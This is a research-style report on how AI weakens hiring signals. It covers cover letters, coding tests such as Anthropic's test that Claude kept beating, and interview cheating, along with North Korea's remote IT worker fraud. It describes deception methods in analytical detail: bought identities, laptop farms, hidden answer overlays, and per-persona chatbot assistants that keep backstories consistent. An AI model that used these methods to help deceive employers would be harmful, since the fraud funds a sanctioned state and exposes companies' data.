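Employers can also notice much more easily when a test becomes a weaker sign of skill than when it becomes a weaker barrier to intruders. In Spence's account, an employer hires people, sees how they perform, and revises its beliefs about what their qualifications mean. If more certificate holders turn out to be incompetent, the employer learns to discount the certificate. Employers get no comparable feedback about whether the test keeps intruders out, because hostile hires are rare and try not to attract attention, and some may do no visible harm for years.

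An employer that reacts only to the loss of skill information may improve its security by accident or make it worse. In the experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, evaluators reading AI-assisted pitches became about 6–9% more interested in paying for costlier evidence, which for job candidates meant an outside check of their claimed expertise. That check might also expose a false work history. According to Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse*, Galdin and Silbert instead suggest short trial contracts, so that employers can judge workers by what they do. A trial may well show within weeks whether someone can do the work, but if the work requires access to the company's systems, a hostile worker has that access from the first day.

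## What do job applications and interviews still tell an employer?

A candidate for a skilled job usually submits something written, often takes a test on a computer at home, and then talks to somebody from the company. In theory, AI should make every stage less informative. Researchers have tested that prediction thoroughly for cover letters, less well for coding tests, and hardly at all for live interviews.

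### Cover letters before and after AI

The best data come from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs, such as building a web page, and workers around the world bid for them with a price and a short written proposal. Employers receive around 60 bids within a few minutes of posting a job, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* Before AI tools, a proposal tailored to the job took time to write, so it helped employers distinguish serious applicants from those who pasted the same text everywhere.

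In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert measured how much employers valued well-fitted proposals for coding jobs. They had a language model score how closely each proposal fitted its job post, and used click records to measure how long the worker had spent on it. Before language models were widely used, raising the score by one standard deviation (roughly the typical gap from the average) improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting their bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had reason to value these proposals, because better-fitting ones had usually taken more effort, and workers who made more effort were more likely to complete the job.

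Once AI tools spread, employers' willingness to pay extra for a tailored proposal fell sharply, and a tailored proposal no longer predicted that a hired worker would finish the job. Freelancer.com launched its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Among proposals written with it, the ones better tailored to the job took less effort on average.

Galdin and Silbert built a model of a job market in which abler workers find good proposals easier to write. They fitted it to data from before AI assistance became common, then simulated who would be hired if employers could learn nothing from proposals. In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. This is partly because abler workers tend to charge more, and without informative proposals employers have little except price to go on. The simulation is an extreme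 case because it removes written signals completely and holds everything else constant.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the effect of the website's AI tool. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, so the researchers compared how those workers' letters changed after the launch with how other workers' letters changed over the same months. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affects both groups equally. But GPT-4 came out a month before the launch, and paying members may have taken it up faster than others, so the researchers had to assume that GPT-4's effect had settled before the launch.

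Their data cover 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by how closely a letter's wording matched the distinctive words in the job post. Using the tool raised that score by an estimated 161%. Workers whose earlier letters were generic gained the most, so the gap between strong and weak letter writers narrowed.

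Cui and colleagues also found that the link between tailoring and callbacks, where the employer opened a private chat with the applicant, weakened by 52%. This figure compares the whole market before and after the launch, without a control group, so it includes any effect GPT-4 and other tools had on letters at the time. The link weakened by 70% for letters written with the website's tool and by 36% for the rest. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool and seem to have grown wary of well-tailored letters in general. Employers who had hired on the site before discounted the letters more than newcomers did.

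The lost information was small in absolute terms. Cui and colleagues estimate that before the tool was introduced, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than the worker's usual letter raised the chance of a callback by about half a percentage point, on an average of roughly 7%. Afterwards, it raised the chance by about a quarter of a point. The tool may have helped its users a little, since access to it was associated with a 5% rise in callbacks, but that result did not hold up in the researchers' robustness checks. They found no change in how many workers employers hired, what they paid, or how many jobs were finished, at least in the first few months.

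*Labor market signals* (2026), a paper in Tilburg University's research collection, reports two field experiments on cover letters. AI improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not increase interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants had used AI valued good human-written letters more. The paper also uses a model to estimate that the loss of information could make matching workers to jobs less efficient.

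| Study | What the researchers measured | What they simulated |
|---|---|---|
| *Making Talk Cheap* | Employers paid much less extra for tailored proposals, and tailoring stopped predicting completed jobs | Employers hire the ablest fifth 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often |
| Cui and colleagues | The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, with no visible change in total hiring | Nothing |
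| *Labor market signals* | Letters improved but interview invitations did not increase | Matching of workers to jobs becomes less efficient |

The two Freelancer.com studies use overlapping data, so they aren't two independent confirmations. The jobs on the site are also small one-off tasks. A company hiring a permanent employee reads the letter alongside a CV and then meets the person, so it has more evidence about the applicant.

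### What employers turn to when letters stop helping

Employers on Freelancer.com relied more on track records after the AI tool arrived. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which the site calculates from past jobs and reviews, grew by 22%, according to Cui and colleagues. A reputation is harder to fake than a cover letter, but it may be a poor guide to skill. In Galdin and Silbert's model, workers' visible characteristics, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. The model estimates ability from workers' bids and the effort behind their proposals, so this figure depends on its assumptions. If it is roughly right, employers replaced a once-informative signal with one that never revealed much about ability.

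Relying on reputation scores instead also creates a security problem. A score belongs to an account, and an employer can't tell whether the person now using the account earned it. Someone who borrows or buys an established account would pass this filter more easily than a skilled, honest beginner.

Other employers reject applications that look machine-made. Kitson (2026) reports in *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* that 89% of employers in the UK and Ireland believe they have turned away real candidates because their applications seemed fake or AI-generated. The figure comes from Greenhouse, which sells recruitment software. Employers rarely learn what became of people they rejected, so the figure measures how many employers are worried and can't show how many good candidates they lost.

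The worry is understandable because employers receive so many applications. In Britain, the Institute of Student Employers (ISE), which surveys companies that recruit students and graduates, counted 141 applications for each graduate role (ISE, 2026). A recruiter with that many letters has to discard most of them quickly.

Cover letters never did much to keep hostile people out, because anyone could pay a better writer to produce one. Their declining usefulness matters for security mainly because it shifts filtering to later stages of hiring.

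### A coding test that Claude kept passing

After the letter, many technical employers give candidates an exercise to do at home. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, a January 2026 post by Tristan Hume on Anthropic's engineering blog, describes how one such exercise stopped working. Hume wrote it for applicants to the team that makes Anthropic's software run faster on specialised chips. From early 2024, candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip. Anthropic let them use AI because it thought a long problem would still let them show their own skill.

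The test worked for a while. Over the next year and a half, about 1,000 candidates took it, and it helped Anthropic hire most of the current team. The candidate with by far the best early score later found a way round a software fault that was blocking a launch. The test was especially useful for assessing people with little on their CVs, and several of the team's strongest engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees.

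By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every human entry within the four-hour limit. Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle, started a second version from that point, and cut the time limit to two hours.

The second version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour, then stopped at what looked like a limit on memory speed, where most human candidates also stopped. It found the way past after Hume told it what score was possible. By the end of the two hours, it had matched the best human result, which came from someone who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model.

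At that point, a candidate who could barely program could have submitted passing work by starting the software and waiting. The test could no longer screen out unskilled people, even if every candidate followed the rules.

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI, but Hume expected a ban to be hard to enforce and wanted candidates to work as they would in the job. Others suggested passing only candidates who clearly beat Claude. But people spend about half of the two hours understanding the problem, and Claude works fast, so a candidate's best strategy might have been to let Claude do the work and watch.

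Hume then tried a new problem based on a difficult piece of real work. Opus 4.5 solved that too, once it had a larger budget for reasoning. Engineers have struggled with the same difficulty on many kinds of hardware, so the model had plenty of relevant training data. It finally failed on a set of puzzles in a tiny, restrictive programming language, which were unlike anything in ordinary work. Early scores on the puzzles agreed well with the quality of candidates' past work.

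The puzzles resemble the job less than the original test did. "Realism may be a luxury we no longer have," Hume wrote. The comparison only covers models up to Opus 4.5, and Anthropic has released stronger ones since, so the puzzles may already have stopped working, as the earlier versions did. At the time of the post, people with unlimited time could still beat Claude. The fastest human solution to the original problem was much faster than any Claude had produced, even after many hours of computation. This advantage is little help to an employer, because few applicants will spend weeks on one application.

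Anthropic was also unusually well placed to keep up, because Hume could try out models before their release and knew the subject deeply. Many employers use much more familiar material in their tests. In India, for example, companies recruit engineers directly from colleges through campus placement drives, and their coding tests rely heavily on standard problems about data structures and algorithms. For *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work*, Goutham and Gu (2026) interviewed 23 engineering and computing students and recent graduates about these drives in September and October 2026. Most of the tests banned AI, but participants doubted that candidates obeyed the ban. One believed that "80 to 90% people cheat" in the online tests, which left selection close to chance.

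That number is one participant's guess about other people. The participants came mostly from Chennai, several joined through referrals, and all attended established institutions. Two other participants also said that candidates could use AI to cheat in online assessments, though one of them refused on principle to cheat. The interviews show that cheating is easy and familiar, but not how common it is.

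### How many candidates use AI during tests and interviews?

In ISE's 2026 survey, 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct by students during assessment and selection, up from 85% in 2025 and 78% in 2024. The most common kinds were unauthorised AI use in interviews and in online assessments. Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026), citing The Guardian, adds that 66% of employers reported at least one graduate misusing AI in an interview.

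The 92% is the share of employers that have suspected at least one candidate of cheating. If one candidate in 100 arouses suspicion, an employer that assesses 250 candidates has a 92% chance of suspecting at least one. Large recruiters assess many people. Times Higher Education's *Large employers hire more apprentices as graduate jobs cut back* (2025) reports that the 155 companies in the 2025 survey hired over 31,000 students from more than 1.8 million applications, an average of about 200 hires and 11,600 applications each. The 92% is therefore consistent with a cheating rate of 1% or 50%.

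ISE's headline figure also combines suspected and proven misconduct, so a recruiter who thought an answer sounded scripted counts the same as one who caught a candidate reading from a screen. ISE's public summary doesn't separate the two, and only members can see its detailed data on misconduct.

Each employer's rules determine what counts as misconduct, and those rules have been changing. ISE's *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025) reported that 45% of employers had given applicants no guidance on when they could use AI, and that 46% had no problem with candidates using it at some stages. By 2026, 82% were offering guidance. Clearer rules should discourage some candidates, but they also turn behaviour that an employer would once have ignored into a recorded breach, which may explain part of the rise from 85% to 92%.

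Other answers in the ISE surveys suggest that cheating really did increase. The share of employers who said they encountered it frequently rose from 7% in 2024 to 15% in 2025. A single incident can't put an employer in that group, so this figure is a better measure of how common cheating is than the headline number, though it still depends on what recruiters believe they saw.

Candidates themselves report a lower figure. Prospects Luminate, a British publication on the graduate job market, cites a 2025 survey in which one in ten students said they had used AI to complete online tests or during interviews. The real share is probably higher, because people tend to under-report behaviour they are ashamed of. Goutham and Gu cite a study by Ling and colleagues in which about 60% of undergraduates said they used AI themselves, while nearly 90% said their peers did, a gap the students attributed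 to embarrassment. That study covered AI use in general, much of it allowed, and cheating in a job interview is harder to admit.

Published estimates of AI use range from one in ten among British students in 2025 to eight or nine in ten, according to one Indian graduate. The two estimates come from different countries and years, and neither is a direct measurement. Employers deciding how far to trust their own interviews have no better number.

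### How often do interviewers notice?

Interviewers can sometimes notice live AI assistance. Chris Morrow, who runs a recruitment agency in Manchester, told reporters that candidates pause while the software works, fill the gap with phrases such as "That's a good question", and then speak too formally, "like they are reading off an Autocue". The agency ends the interview when this happens.

As Tech Times UK points out, honest people also pause and speak formally. Someone interviewing in a second language may well do both, and so may a nervous graduate who has memorised answers. An agency that ends interviews over those signs never learns whether it was right, so Morrow's confidence doesn't show how many cheats the agency catches or how many honest candidates it sends away.

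An interviewer can suspect more honest candidates than cheats, even when cheating is fairly common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten candidates in 100 use live assistance, that the interviewer spots half of them, and that one honest candidate in ten also seems suspicious. The interviewer then misses five cheats and suspects the other five along with nine honest people, so nearly two-thirds of the suspects are honest.

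Some cheating tools are even harder for interviewers to notice. SHRM, an American association for human resources staff, describes software that displays answers on the candidate's screen in a layer that screen sharing doesn't reveal. Interviewers learned to watch for candidates glancing at a second monitor or a phone, but a candidate using an overlay looks at the screen and appears to be working. SHRM says interviewers can't detect these overlays without special tools.

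In ISE's 2025 survey, 30% of employers had no approach to detecting or dealing with misconduct. The most common measures among the rest were written policies and time limits on assessments. Time limits hinder candidates who have to look up answers, but they favour those whose software answers in seconds.

Most of the other numbers come from companies that sell hiring products. Those selling protection against fake candidates benefit when employers are alarmed, while test vendors benefit when employers are reassured. SHRM quotes a 2026 report from the vendor Fabric in which 59% of hiring managers suspected candidates of using AI during live assessments. Like the Greenhouse survey, it measures suspicion rather than confirmed use. According to ace.media, a 2026 report from Clevry, which sells assessments, concludes that employers can manage the risk with better test design and simple deterrents.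 Employers can't learn from either report how often their own interviewers are fooled.

Researchers could answer that by staging interviews in which they tell half the candidates to use live assistance and half to answer unaided, then asking experienced interviewers to say which were which. This would give a detection rate and a false positive rate for each kind of tool and question. Unlike the evaluators in Cowgill and colleagues' study of written pitches, the interviewers would not know in advance who had used AI.

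Even without such an experiment, Hume's post gives some reason to doubt the questions themselves. In 2023 Hume wrote a live interview question meant to test problem solving more than knowledge. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the second. Anthropic still uses the question because its other live questions are no more resistant to AI, so it must rely on the interviewer to tell whether the candidate is doing the thinking.

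### Preparation that leaves nothing to detect

AI also helps candidates before the interview starts. Almost all of the 23 people Goutham and Gu interviewed had used it to prepare for placements or job interviews. Several ran mock interviews with a chatbot, and one told it to grade the answers with brutal honesty. Another pasted in the job advertisement and both interviewers' LinkedIn profiles and asked which questions to expect. Companies often announced their shortlists the day before the interviews, so one participant prepared overnight. Another had AI teach them the JavaScript concepts they needed in two hours.

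A chatbot can give a candidate the vocabulary and likely questions for a job in an evening, with no tutor or classmate who might remember the candidate later. A supervised interview without devices doesn't prevent this, because the candidate got the help beforehand. Good candidates have always prepared, though, and someone who learns a subject overnight does know some of it the next day.

AI also weakens the grades that decide who gets an interview. Many companies recruiting on Indian campuses set a minimum grade average. Students described closed-book, handwritten exams that rewarded repeating the expected phrases from the lecturer's notes. They used AI to predict the questions and write answers of the right length to memorise. Nobody cheated in the exam hall, but the exam no longer showed that the student understood the subject. Some participants said the exams had this weakness long before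 AI.

Several participants said they did their own work when they expected to explain it to someone in person. One avoided using AI for presentations because they feared questions they could not answer. Another had noticed that students who used AI on a project lost confidence when they had to present it in a placement interview. A conversation about a candidate's past work therefore still seems to reveal something, though how much depends on how well the candidate has rehearsed. One participant studied AI-written code closely enough to explain it to a teacher, partly to hide where it came from.

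That account suggests that live interviews still help with security when candidates have only rehearsed. A candidate can rehearse an explanation of one project, but answering unexpected questions about why it failed, what they tried first and who disagreed with them takes either real experience or software that invents details quickly and consistently. The same interview can therefore expose a coached candidate and miss one who is using such software live.

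### When software conducts the interview

In a one-way video interview, candidates record answers to set questions. Many companies now let AI score the recordings, and some employers no longer have a person listen in the first round. Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, reports on a study of this practice by Akshat Lakhiwal of the University of Georgia and three colleagues.

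In a study of hundreds of online job seekers, those who knew that AI would evaluate them admitted to considerably more exaggeration and deceptive embellishment than those who expected a human, and an analysis of their recordings confirmed the difference. The AI system, a popular one in the industry, scored people who stretched the truth as highly as people who honestly had the qualifications. Human evaluators who watched the videos seemed to notice the exaggeration. They generally marked it down and gave their best ratings to candidates who came across as authentic.

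This is the only study here that tests how well interviewers judge honesty, which matters more to security than fluency does. It compares one AI system with one group of human raters, and embellishing a CV is very different from working for a hostile organisation. Still, the raters judged honesty imperfectly but better than the software did, which suggests that an employer loses some ability to detect dishonesty when it takes people out of the first round.

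The researchers also found that candidates exaggerated less when told what the system would look at, such as facial expressions, keywords and tone. These candidates behaved as authentically as those who expected a human evaluator. That makes sense for nervous people who would otherwise guess at the criteria. But a candidate who intends to deceive could use the same explanation as a list of things to fake, and Lakhiwal acknowledges that earlier research found applicants gaming criteria they knew about.

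One-way interviews are also the easiest kind to pass with generated answers, because nobody asks follow-up questions and candidates can read out a prepared text without having to defend it. In 2025, AI-only systems were still uncommon among ISE's employers, and people conducted nearly all in-person interviews and group exercises. But 62% of those employers expected to use AI in recruitment in future, and with 141 applications for every graduate role, the first interview is an obvious place to save time.

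## What does North Korea's remote-worker fraud show?

North Korea's government uses the same methods as ordinary job-interview cheats to place thousands of workers in foreign companies under false names, then takes most of their pay to help fund its weapons programmes. Prosecutors, security companies and an AI developer have each seen part of the operation, which makes it the best-documented case of hostile applicants getting past skill tests.

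### From a false name to a salary

The workers take remote jobs, mostly in software, and do them from North Korea, China, Russia and elsewhere. One team exposed itself by applying for a job at Nisos, an American company that investigates this kind of fraud. According to Nisos' *People, Process, Personas*, the team had an administrator, team leads and up to 22 operatives, each running one to four personas.

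A persona is a false applicant, usually built on a real person's details. Operatives bought identities and accounts from brokers for $20 to $200 each, then used public websites to check that the Social Security number was valid. They opened new email and LinkedIn accounts in the person's name. They also fraudulently obtained driver's licences through state websites and altered the photographs to match whoever would appear on camera. When an employer asked for references, operatives vouched for each other under other false names.

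A background check can come back clean because it examines the history of the real American whose identity the worker is using. Altered photographs make it harder to notice that the person on the call is someone else.

After the interview, the employer mails a laptop to its new worker, who needs somebody in the right country to receive it. This person, called a facilitator, is paid to support the fraudulent worker. The facilitator plugs in the laptop at home and sets it up so that the worker can control it from abroad. The employer then sees the laptop on an ordinary American home connection. A home or office that runs several employers' laptops this way is called a laptop farm.

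Nisos found at least three ways the work could be done. The operative could attend the meetings and either write the code or pay an outsider to write it. Or an American could attend the meetings while the operative wrote the code, probably for half the pay each. The salary often goes to the bank account of a third party, who keeps a fee and sends the rest abroad.

The employer gets working code for its money but also loses information. Most workers have to record their screens to prove to their managers that they are working, so they almost always take company data, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). Some go on to steal more and demand money for it.

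### The scheme before chatbots

In May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, three American agencies described the fraud at length in *Guidance on the Democratic People's Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2022). The guidance covers nearly every part of the later scheme. Workers forged documents with Photoshop or paid a forgery company. They rented other people's accounts on freelance websites and hired foreign freelancers, who usually did not know they were working for North Koreans. The agencies listed bidding for many projects and winning few as a warning sign, so the workers were already applying in bulk.

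The agencies also described the workers as highly skilled. North Korea recruits promising pupils from secondary schools, and about 30,000 students were studying computing and communications at its top universities. Many workers received more training abroad. Some could earn over $300,000 a year, though the government withheld up to 90% of overseas workers' wages. The agencies reported cases of forced labour, so the hostile intent often belongs more to the state than to the worker.

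People with that training had little trouble with coding tests, but speaking English and showing their faces seem to have been harder. The workers preferred text chat to video calls, and they used outsiders to deal with customers when a North Korean might have been found out.

The U.S. Department of Justice described one such operation in December 2024 in *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted for Carrying Out Multi-Year Fraudulent Information Technology*. Two North Korean companies, one in China and one in Russia, employed at least 130 workers and earned at least $88 million over about six years. If the workforce stayed the same size, that is about $9,400 a month per worker, close to the $10,000 that managers ordered some of them to earn. The companies held "socialism competitions" with prizes for the top earners. They paid Americans to attend interviews and meetings under false names.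 When one employer refused a worker's extortion demand, the worker published the employer's confidential information, which cost the employer hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Other cases began just as early. TechTarget's *DOJ indicts 5 individuals in North Korea IT worker scam* describes a group that allegedly got workers into at least 64 American businesses between April 2018 and August 2024. *3 North Koreans infiltrated US companies in 'staggering' alleged telework fraud* (Mallin, 2024) describes a group that allegedly used the identities of 60 Americans to get remote jobs, starting in October 2020. The American in that case, Christina Chapman, kept 90 laptops at her Arizona home and helped North Koreans get 309 jobs that paid $17.1 million. A court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025.

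These schemes continued after ChatGPT's release, so their totals include activity from before and after it. But American companies had been hiring North Korean remote workers for at least four years before the release.

### What Anthropic saw in its chat logs

Anthropic used public reports and information from other companies to find a large number of Claude accounts that belonged to the scheme. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) classifies 61% of the operators' activity on these accounts as frontend development (the parts of a website or app that users see), 26% as general programming, 10% as interview preparation, and 3% as backend development (work on servers). Anthropic judged that about 80% of the use was consistent with someone holding a job.

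The operators therefore used Claude far more for keeping jobs than for getting them. The first months of work are less likely to expose someone who bluffed through the interview when that person can keep using the same tool every day.

Anthropic concluded that the operators could not do the work unaided. It illustrates this with sample prompts, labeled as simulated, that include questions about how to use Outlook, how to check whether the programming language Go was installed, and what a colleague meant by a message about the season's first picnic. Anthropic believes that the need for training used to limit the scheme and that AI has effectively removed this limit.

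The logs support part of that. Somebody who asks how to use Outlook probably has little experience of office work, but a capable developer may well ask Claude to build a web page. Anthropic could read what the operators typed, but it couldn't watch their interviews or see what employers thought of their work. Its statement that they held jobs at Fortune 500 companies rests on public reporting.

Weak operators also probably account for more of the logs than strong ones. Someone who needs help with every task sends far more messages than someone who needs it once a week, and a trained developer who uses another company's model doesn't appear at all. Anthropic's evidence shows that some unskilled operators rely on AI, but it can't show what share of the workforce they make up.

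Okta, which sells login and identity services, had reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier in *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams*. Okta's researchers say AI lets "minimally skilled" workers hold engineering jobs long enough to make the scheme worthwhile. They tracked which online services the facilitators signed in to, including tools for writing CVs, rehearsing interviews on a webcam and managing many phone and messaging accounts at once.

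Okta could not see what anyone did after logging in, so its account of how people used the tools is informed guesswork. One guess is that facilitators who signed in to recruiters' software posted fake job advertisements. That would have let them study real applicants' CVs and learn which applications the screening software rated highly.

### Interviews with ChatGPT, recorded by the operators

Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence about security threats, had more direct evidence. One group of operators recorded all its video calls, and the company's researchers watched some of the recordings. The company's August 2026 report, *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*, describes how the workers, whom it calls PurpleDelta, got through interviews. Software turned the interviewer's speech into text, and the operator pasted the question into ChatGPT and repeated the answer.

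On many occasions, operators read the answer out word for word even when it was wrong. Recorded Future attributes this to poor English, weak knowledge of the subject, or both. These were live interviews with follow-up questions, and the person answering could not judge whether the answers were right.

The operators also created a separate ChatGPT assistant for each persona and set it up to answer in character, keep the backstory consistent and avoid generic phrases. Such an assistant can help answer even unexpected questions about a past project.

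Recorded Future does not say which of the recorded interviews led to offers, so some of the wrong answers may have lost the operator the job. But at least ten organisations very probably employed people from the groups it studied. In one recorded meeting, a manager praised an operator's coding while complaining about a last-minute absence and poor communication.

The code the manager praised may have come from the operator, ChatGPT, a colleague or some mixture of them, and an employer who sees only the finished code can't easily tell which. During a technical meeting at one employer, a contact on Telegram, who had apparently been helping with the job, told the operator to try to find an easy assignment because the contact would be away for a birthday. Another contact was asking the operator for urgent help during the same meeting.

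The manager's complaint fits how the operators spent the rest of their time. One of them worked at an AI company as "Patrick" while interviewing at a physical therapy technology company as "Michael Brown". When an interview clashed with a meeting at an existing job, they tended to choose the interview, and their performance reviews suffered. Okta's researchers argue that even a few weeks or months in each job can be profitable if there are enough jobs. If so, an employer who quickly dismisses a poor worker protects itself but does little harm to the scheme.

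### How 22 people got 76 job offers

The group that Recorded Future studied applied to more than 1,100 companies, sometimes sending 60 applications a day or applying for the same job under several names. Nisos (2026) counted the results of similar efforts by the team it had uncovered, from December 2024 to September 2025.

| Stage | Whole team | Per operative | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
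| Applications | 166,893 | 7,586 | |
| Interviews | 21,645 | 984 | 13% |
| Offers | 76 | 3.5 | 0.35% |

About one application in eight passed the written stage, but only one interview in 285 led to an offer. The team sent about 2,200 applications for a single offer. Any one employer looking at its own records would have had little reason to worry, because it had almost certainly rejected the operative.

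Even so, the average operative received an offer about every two and a half months. If each interview independently has a 0.35% chance of producing an offer, 984 interviews give about a 97% chance of at least one. If employers had made offers half as often, the chance would still have been 82%. They would have had to make offers about 33 times less often to bring it down to 10%.

The number of attempts matters more, but no single employer controls it. With 100 interviews instead of 984, an operative would have had a 30% chance of an offer.

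Hiring for one job often involves several interviews, so the share of hiring processes that ended in an offer must have been higher than 0.35%. This hardly affects the 97%, because an operative who averages 3.5 offers is unlikely to get none, whether those offers came from 984 single interviews or from 400 processes with two or three rounds each.

Differences between operatives would affect an individual's chance of getting in more than the team's. If half the team spoke English too badly to get any offers and the other half received all 76, an operative picked at random would have about a 50% chance. The team as a whole would still be almost certain to get in.

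The pace is also surprising, since 984 interviews over nine months come to about five every working day for each operative, on top of any jobs they already held. Many were probably short calls with a recruiter, or perhaps automated. Nisos gives its counts as minimums, so the true numbers may be higher. But the team tracked its applications, interviews and offers on a shared dashboard, and operatives who expected their managers to read it had some reason to exaggerate.

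Nisos has no comparison with honest applicants, so it's hard to say how well the interviews worked. If an employer holds 20 interviews, across all rounds, to fill one post, its average candidate gets one offer for every 20 interviews. The operatives did about 14 times worse than that, which would suggest that interviewers were still rejecting them for bad answers, bad English or odd behaviour. But if recruiters speak briefly to 100 people for every post, the operatives did only about three times worse than average.

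The counts also don't show what AI contributed, because Nisos has no figures for a similar team without it. The team used AI to write CVs, rehearse and suggest answers during interviews. If AI had made interviews easy to pass, the team would probably have received more than one offer in 285. The figures fit better with AI helping the operatives get a very large number of interviews, most of which they still failed.

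The team was offered 76 jobs, with salaries from about $55,000 to $230,000. If it had accepted them all and kept them for a year, it would have earned between $4 million and $17 million. The team was unlikely to keep every job that long, but it could fail hundreds of interviews for each job and still make money.

### Are the workers skilled or not?

Anthropic and Okta describe people who can barely do the work, but the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) says the workers "often possess high-level skills in IT-related work" and are looking for jobs in a wider range of areas, such as blockchain applications. The United States and ten allied countries issued this joint warning on July 31, 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

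The governments don't publish the evidence behind that sentence, and it may partly repeat an old assessment, since it resembles the American guidance of 2022. But it fits what is known about North Korean training, and the workers satisfied employers for years before chatbots existed. The governments have also seen cases from many countries, while Anthropic saw only people who chose to use Claude.

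Both descriptions can be true because the person in the interview may not be the person who does the work. For *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations*, the independent researcher McKenzie (2026) persuaded one group to grant access to its two Slack workspaces and followed a new recruit called Jasmine through her first three weeks. The group's "callers", chosen for their spoken English, attended interviews and client meetings, while its "developers" did the technical work.

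Jasmine had no technical skills and had never been in an interview. Within days, the group had given her a persona and booked her a meeting with a client's chief executive. Her colleagues used ChatGPT to write the persona's life story, including a timed five-minute introduction for her to recite. The instructions for generating work histories included the rule "No U.S. companies", which makes the histories hard for an American employer to check. Operatives already working for the same client were to handle the technical side.

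Jasmine's messages alone would make the group look unskilled, though a client who saw only the code might think its members were skilled. The line between skilled and unskilled workers is not always clear. One of the group's developers was billing for work on Auth0, a login product, after telling colleagues that he had no experience with it. Even a competent programmer may need to learn a particular product overnight, and chatbots are good at helping with that.

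AI mainly helps a trained developer with poor English handle the conversation, and the coding test was never much of a barrier. For a recruit like Jasmine, the group needs AI, a colleague or both to provide everything except the voice. A hard technical question might have exposed her if nobody was feeding her the answer. But an employer can't know in advance which kind of operative it is interviewing.

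If AI had completely removed the training limit, the workforce should be growing quickly, but the public estimates are too vague to show whether it is. American agencies referred to "thousands" of workers in 2022, and the FBI still did in October 2026. The workforce could have doubled in that time, but these estimates give no evidence of a much larger one.

### Paid stand-ins and the raids of autumn 2026

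On October 13, 2026, the FBI warned that dozens of North Korean teams were paying Americans and others to do more of the work for them. Some appeared on camera or sat for interviews. Others verified false identities, lent their networking accounts or hosted laptops. Some took drug tests or gave fingerprints in place of the remote worker.

The operatives find helpers by advertising simple freelance tasks on well-known job boards. They often claim to be Chinese or other East Asian workers who need a temporary American presence, or Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. They look for Americans in financial trouble, who may be less likely to ask questions. Some helpers don't know whom they are working for. Operatives have threatened other helpers with violence to keep them from quitting.

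A human stand-in gets past checks that software can't. An interviewer watching for signs of AI help will find none, because a real person is speaking naturally. As in the British visa tests, the result then reflects the stand-in's skills instead of the applicant's.

Operatives also subcontract entire jobs. The FBI reports that they increasingly get hired by Western companies and then pay freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or nearby countries, a fraction of the salary to do the work. They also hire such freelancers to fill in applications by hand and attend interviews. An employer may therefore have interviewed one person, checked the papers of another, and received its code from a third. That third person may be a competent programmer who writes good code but has never heard of the company's security rules.

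The FBI says operatives made the shift to avoid better detection, withstand police action and hold more jobs at once. If AI alone could get an operative through the whole hiring process, operatives would have less need to pay people to help. The shift therefore suggests that employers' checks on identity and location had begun to work, although it could also mean that hired help is cheap enough to use alongside AI.

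On the day of the warning, prosecutors announced charges against 14 people, two arrests and the seizure of about 187 devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions to Combat North Korean Remote IT Worker* (2026). Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* that agents had raided more than 40 homes in Texas between September 21 and 25.

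According to Greig, prosecutors accuse the two arrested Americans of helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies in 17 states between 2019 and 2026. The two allegedly hosted laptops and helped workers get and use false identity documents. The Justice Department did not say whether the two had any connection to the Texas homes. An earlier case ended in prison sentences for two other Americans, whose laptop farms had helped place workers at more than 100 companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.

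The seizures match the FBI's observation that teams now spread their laptops over many homes, with fewer in each. Agents seized an average of fewer than five devices per home searched, whereas Chapman had kept 90 laptops in a single house. The scheme now loses fewer laptops when one home is raided, but each additional home adds another paid stranger who could talk to the police.

### How much of the growth is due to AI?

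The scheme has almost certainly grown, but nobody can say exactly how much. *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded 220% over the past 12 months* (Gerut, 2025) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found workers had got into more than 320 companies in a year, up 220%. That implies about 100 companies the year before. CrowdStrike credits most of the workers' success to automating the process of getting and keeping jobs, and describes them using AI at every stage.

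CrowdStrike can count only the cases its investigators come across. Chapman's house in Arizona alone supported 309 jobs over roughly three years. That is about 100 a year, as many as CrowdStrike's figures imply for the entire scheme in the year to mid-2024, so the earlier total must have been far too low. After several years of official warnings, more companies were also looking for these workers, so the count would have risen even if the fraud had not.

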